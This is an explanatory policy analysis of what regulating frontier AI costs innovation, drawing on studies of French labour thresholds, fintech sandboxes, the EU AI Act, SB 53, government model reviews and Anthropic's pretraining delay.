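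French labour law allows a sharper comparison, because a company takes on many new legal duties when it reaches 50 employees, such as having to set up a works council. Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen (2023), in *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, reasoned that a company with 48 employees has less to gain from a new product than one with 30, since success would probably take it to 50. As they predicted, the share of companies that innovate falls among those just below the threshold, and these companies increase innovation less when demand for their products rises.

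A working version of the study estimated that the rules reduced innovation across the economy by about 5.4%, a loss to consumers equivalent to a 2.2% cut in their spending. Four fifths of the loss came from individual companies innovating less. The rest came from fewer companies entering the market and from activity shifting towards smaller companies.

The French rules reduced only the number of small improvements. The economists identified radical inventions by how often later patents cited them and how novel the patent text was, and found no decline in these. A research brief from the Cato Institute, a free-market think tank, explains that a company willing to accept the extra duties has a reason to aim for a big success, since a small one would leave it just above the threshold. The rules also encouraged inventions that replace workers with machines, which is presumably not the kind of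 innovation French legislators wanted.

A regulator can also make it easier to start something new. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority set up the first regulatory sandbox, in which a financial start-up can test a product on a limited number of real customers, under supervision, before it meets every requirement for a full launch. The regulator admitted companies in successive groups, so Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues (2024), in *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding*, could track each group as it joined. After entering, companies raised 15% more capital, and their probability of raising any rose by 50% (from 20% to 30%, for example). They were also more likely to survive and filed more patents.

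Some of this may reflect the regulator's skill in choosing promising companies, although the staggered entry reduces that problem. Investors may also treat admission as an endorsement. The results cover funding, survival and patents, so they don't show whether the sandbox companies' customers were any safer. But they suggest that close contact with a regulator can help a young company that investors find hard to judge.

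### Do these results apply to frontier AI?

Frontier developers are very different from the businesses in these studies. Many apps earn so little that a modest legal bill wipes out the profit, while the biggest AI training runs cost hundreds of millions of dollars. The leading developers also don't need a sandbox to attract investors. Anthropic, for example, listed its shares on Nasdaq in November 2026. The French result on radical inventions is mildly reassuring, because a company training a frontier model is trying to make a large advance. But French labour rules can't stop a company from selling its product, so the result provides little evidence about the effects of a regulator that could block a release.

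Companies that build products on frontier models resemble the companies GDPR affected more closely than frontier developers do, because they are numerous, often small, and unable to predict which product will succeed. GDPR is therefore a better guide to how much innovation would be lost under rules on how people use AI than under rules on the few companies that train the largest models.

Thresholds could still affect developers. A company just under SB 53's limit of $500 million in annual revenue faces a small version of the French incentive, but it is unlikely to stay small because publishing a safety framework costs very little compared with the revenue it would give up. A threshold based on computing power could have more effect, since a developer could train a model just below it, but that developer would fall behind within months if its competitors kept using more.

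### What the AI Act and SB 53 cost

Two commonly cited figures are that complying with the EU AI Act could add up to 17% to the cost of an AI system, and could cost as much as €400,000 for some systems. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) and *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) both cite these upper limits, but neither paper measured them. The 17% figure dates from 2021, two years before legislators agreed on the Act's rules for general-purpose models, so it can't include what those rules cost OpenAI or Google.

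*Red Teaming AI Policy* points out that compliance costs give a company a reason to avoid as much of the EU AI Act as it can, while fines of up to 7% of global revenue give it a reason to follow the letter of the law. Companies are therefore likely to redesign products to fall outside a regulated category, which costs money without making anyone safer.

Industry groups give higher numbers. *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*, an article in The Parliament Magazine, cites a German AI Association study that estimates a yearly cost of €300,000 per company, including more than €200,000 for certification. The article is advocacy and the association represents the companies that would pay, so their estimates may be too high. But even if the true cost is half the study's figure, €150,000 a year is a serious burden for a start-up with revenue of €1 million, at 15% of revenue, compared with 0.0015%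 for a company with revenue of €10 billion.

By November 2025 the European Commission itself wanted to amend the Act to cut these costs. According to Council of the EU documents on the proposal, governments had been late to designate the authorities and testing bodies that the Act needs, and technical standards for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, weren't ready. Companies would have had to comply without knowing what counted as compliance. The European Commission's *Simpler digital rules help EU businesses grow* (2025) estimated that a wider package covering AI, cybersecurity and data could save businesses up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029.

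The Commission first proposed to start the high-risk duties once the standards were ready. The German AI Association (2026) welcomed the package but objected that companies can't plan around an uncertain date. The version that took effect in the summer of 2026 has fixed dates, according to ACT's *What European Startups and SMEs Should Know* (2026). Duties for uses such as recruitment, education and credit scoring now start in December 2027, 16 months later than planned, and those for AI inside products such as lifts and toys start in August 2028. Developers of general-purpose models got no extension.

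The amendments also create an EU-wide AI sandbox that gives priority to small companies. ACT, a trade group for small technology firms, expects it to remove much of the practical risk for its members if they can get in. Nobody appears to have evaluated an AI sandbox the way Cornelli and colleagues evaluated the British financial one, so this benefit is unproven. A sandbox also works best when the regulator knows what full approval would require, and in 2026 European regulators often didn't.

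The evidence on SB 53 is more indirect. AEI's *How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the US?* warns that compliance estimates are unreliable, and describes an attempt to estimate the hours that other rules would take by asking chatbots to act as compliance officers. It is easier to see which requirements California's legislators dropped. SB 1047, an earlier bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required yearly outside audits, safety procedures before training and the ability to shut a model down completely. The law firm ZwillGen lists these among the requirements missing from SB 53.

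SB 53 also set lower maximum fines than SB 1047 had proposed. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, SB 1047 would have allowed penalties of up to 10% of a model's computing cost for a first violation and 30% for later ones. For a model that cost $200 million in computing, those maximums would have been $20 million and $60 million, compared with $1 million per violation under SB 53.

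SB 53 doesn't seem to have slowed the companies it covers. Since it took effect in January 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI have released several major models, and METR's estimate of the doubling time for the length of tasks AI can do has fallen from about 4.3 months to 3.6 months. AI might have progressed even faster without the law, but a large slowdown would be hard to miss. Most of the companies had already written safety frameworks, which would help explain why any slowdown was small.

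### What a 30-day review costs

Delay is easier to calculate than lost projects. Executive Order 14409 allows the government up to 30 days with a covered model before trusted partners get it. On METR's trend, the length of task that AI can complete doubles every 3.6 months, or about 110 days, so it grows about 21% in 30 days. If the best model can do 27-hour tasks when the review starts, the trend would reach about 33 hours by the end.

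The developer's researchers can keep working on the next model while officials test the current one, so a review doesn't reduce the country's progress by 21%. If every model waits 30 days, customers always have the models they would otherwise have had a month earlier. That puts them about 17% behind where they would have been (1 − 1/1.21), and the gap doesn't widen with each release. Companies already test models before launch, so some of the review can run alongside that testing. A model that can handle 21% longer tasks also isn't necessarily worth 21% more to its users.

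The 21% is too low in other circumstances. The order sets no time limit on deciding whether a model is covered, so the wait can be longer than 30 days. A shutdown of models already on sale, like the one in June, also takes away tools that customers depend on. A shortage of testers can lengthen the wait too. CAISI had finished about two evaluations a month up to May 2026. If five companies each updated a model every week and every update needed a review, more than 20 reviews would be needed each month. Companies would have to queue or stop making small updates, so a government that wants to reduce delay should probably spend more on testers.

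Innovation also slows more if a developer can't use its new model for its own research. AI companies increasingly use their models to help build the next ones. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic is now progressing about twice as fast as it used to. METR wouldn't be surprised by anything between 1.3 and 3 times, and guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. A company that has to do research with an older model takes longer to build the next one, so the delays accumulate.

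### How much time a pause buys

Under its November 2026 policies, Anthropic delayed the start of its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text, by at least six weeks. It also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using any new frontier model for research that makes future models more capable. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls for a law requiring every frontier company to wait 60 to 90 days.

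The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, estimated the effects of such measures, and *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) reports the results. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same model to predict when superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, would arrive.

| Measure | What has to wait | Lifland's median estimate | Gould and Bostock's delay to superintelligence |
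|---|---|---|---|
| One six-week delay | The start of one pretraining run | 2–3 days to dangerous capabilities | Not estimated |
| 14-day wait for each new model | Its use in capabilities research | About 2 weeks to full automation of AI research, 4 weeks to automation of nearly all white-collar work | 37 days |
| 60-day wait for each new model | Its use in capabilities research | About 2 months and 3.5–5 months respectively, for a wait of 60–90 days | 126 days |

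By the simple calculation, six weeks would correspond to 30% growth in task length. Lifland's estimate is much smaller because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay. He thinks two to three days is slightly too low. The 14-day wait matters more because it applies to each new model and keeps researchers from using their best tool. But even a 60-day wait at each step adds up to only about four months, because researchers keep using the previous model, which is nearly as good.

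Both analyses use the same model of how AI speeds up its own development, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation. Lifland describes the estimates for the longer wait as highly uncertain, and they rest on the generous assumptions that the wait starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. The AI Futures Project wants a far longer slowdown, so it has little reason to exaggerate what short slowdowns achieve.

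The estimate that a six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by two or three days should reassure people who worry about innovation, because it probably postpones useful ones by about as little. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic has used the time for security. The company is moving more than 100 extra employees to safety projects, has set up restricted computing clusters, and has fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its systems. The delay may slow innovation mainly by taking up the time of those employees, who would otherwise have been improving the product.

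Investors didn't seem worried either. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the morning the delay made headlines, although index funds also had to buy the stock that day. The post adds that outsiders never saw the original November schedule, so they can't check how long the delay is.

### Who pays

The table compares these costs with those of other approaches. The estimates vary widely in quality, and the insurance figure is the earlier illustration for $10 billion of cover.

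| Approach | Main cost | Rough size | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary testing before release | Delay | Up to 30 days for a covered model, plus the time to decide whether it is covered | Developers that take part, and their customers |
| Transparency law such as SB 53 | Staff time | Small for a company with over $500 million in revenue | The largest developers |
| Detailed rules on AI uses, as in the EU | Compliance, fewer new firms | Up to €400,000 for some systems | Mainly small firms |
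| Compulsory catastrophe insurance | Capital | Perhaps $500 million a year | The largest developers |
| Emergency shutdown | Lost access | 18 days in June 2026 | Customers and the developer |

Fixed costs hurt small firms most. A legislature can exempt them, as California did for the heavier duties in SB 53. But the EU's high-risk rules depend mainly on what a system is used for, so they can still cover a five-person company that sells hiring software.

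Partnerships can favour large companies even when no rule requires it. A developer needs security staff, lawyers and spare engineers to support government testers, and those that can provide them also gain access to officials, intelligence about attackers and a say in drafting the standards. A start-up with 30 employees can't offer the government engineers and computing time as Anthropic can. The reported American framework applies only to the most advanced closed models, which spares small developers the work but also excludes them from discussions with the government. Sandboxes avoid much of this problem when they reserve places for small firms, so Britain's experience with them may be most useful for companies well behind the frontier.

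Voluntary schemes also set careful companies back more than careless ones. Amodei writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead for safety, and he gave the delayed release of Mythos as an example in October. Anthropic warned in the prospectus for its stock market listing that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors", as Tech Trenches quotes it. Leading American companies are often only a few months apart. If a company with a three-month lead were the only one to adopt the 14-day wait, a 37-day delay would use up about 40% of its lead. If all its rivals waited too, their order would stay roughly the same. A compulsory waiting period would therefore ease the problem that led Anthropic to drop its promise to pause.

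A binding rule doesn't fully remove the difference. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz doubts that any requirement for risk reports could stop a determined company from gaming it. A careful developer would do the work properly, while a careless one would hire someone to write a good report. Companies would have less room to game rules that officials can check easily, such as one based on the date a company first used a model for research, though checking even that date requires access to the company's records.

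An American waiting period would not bind Chinese developers, but they might gain less from it than American companies fear. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six to seven months behind the US and would be 13 to 14 months behind if its companies couldn't follow American ones. Chinese companies learn from American models by training on those models' answers and by copying proven methods. If American companies held back releases for longer, Chinese companies would have fewer new models to learn from, so the gap might stay about the same. Limits on the computing power that American companies use for research would shrink their lead but probably not eliminate it, according to the analysis. The argument depends on how much Chinese companies gain by following, which is hard to measure, and it is weaker if they can steal unreleased models.
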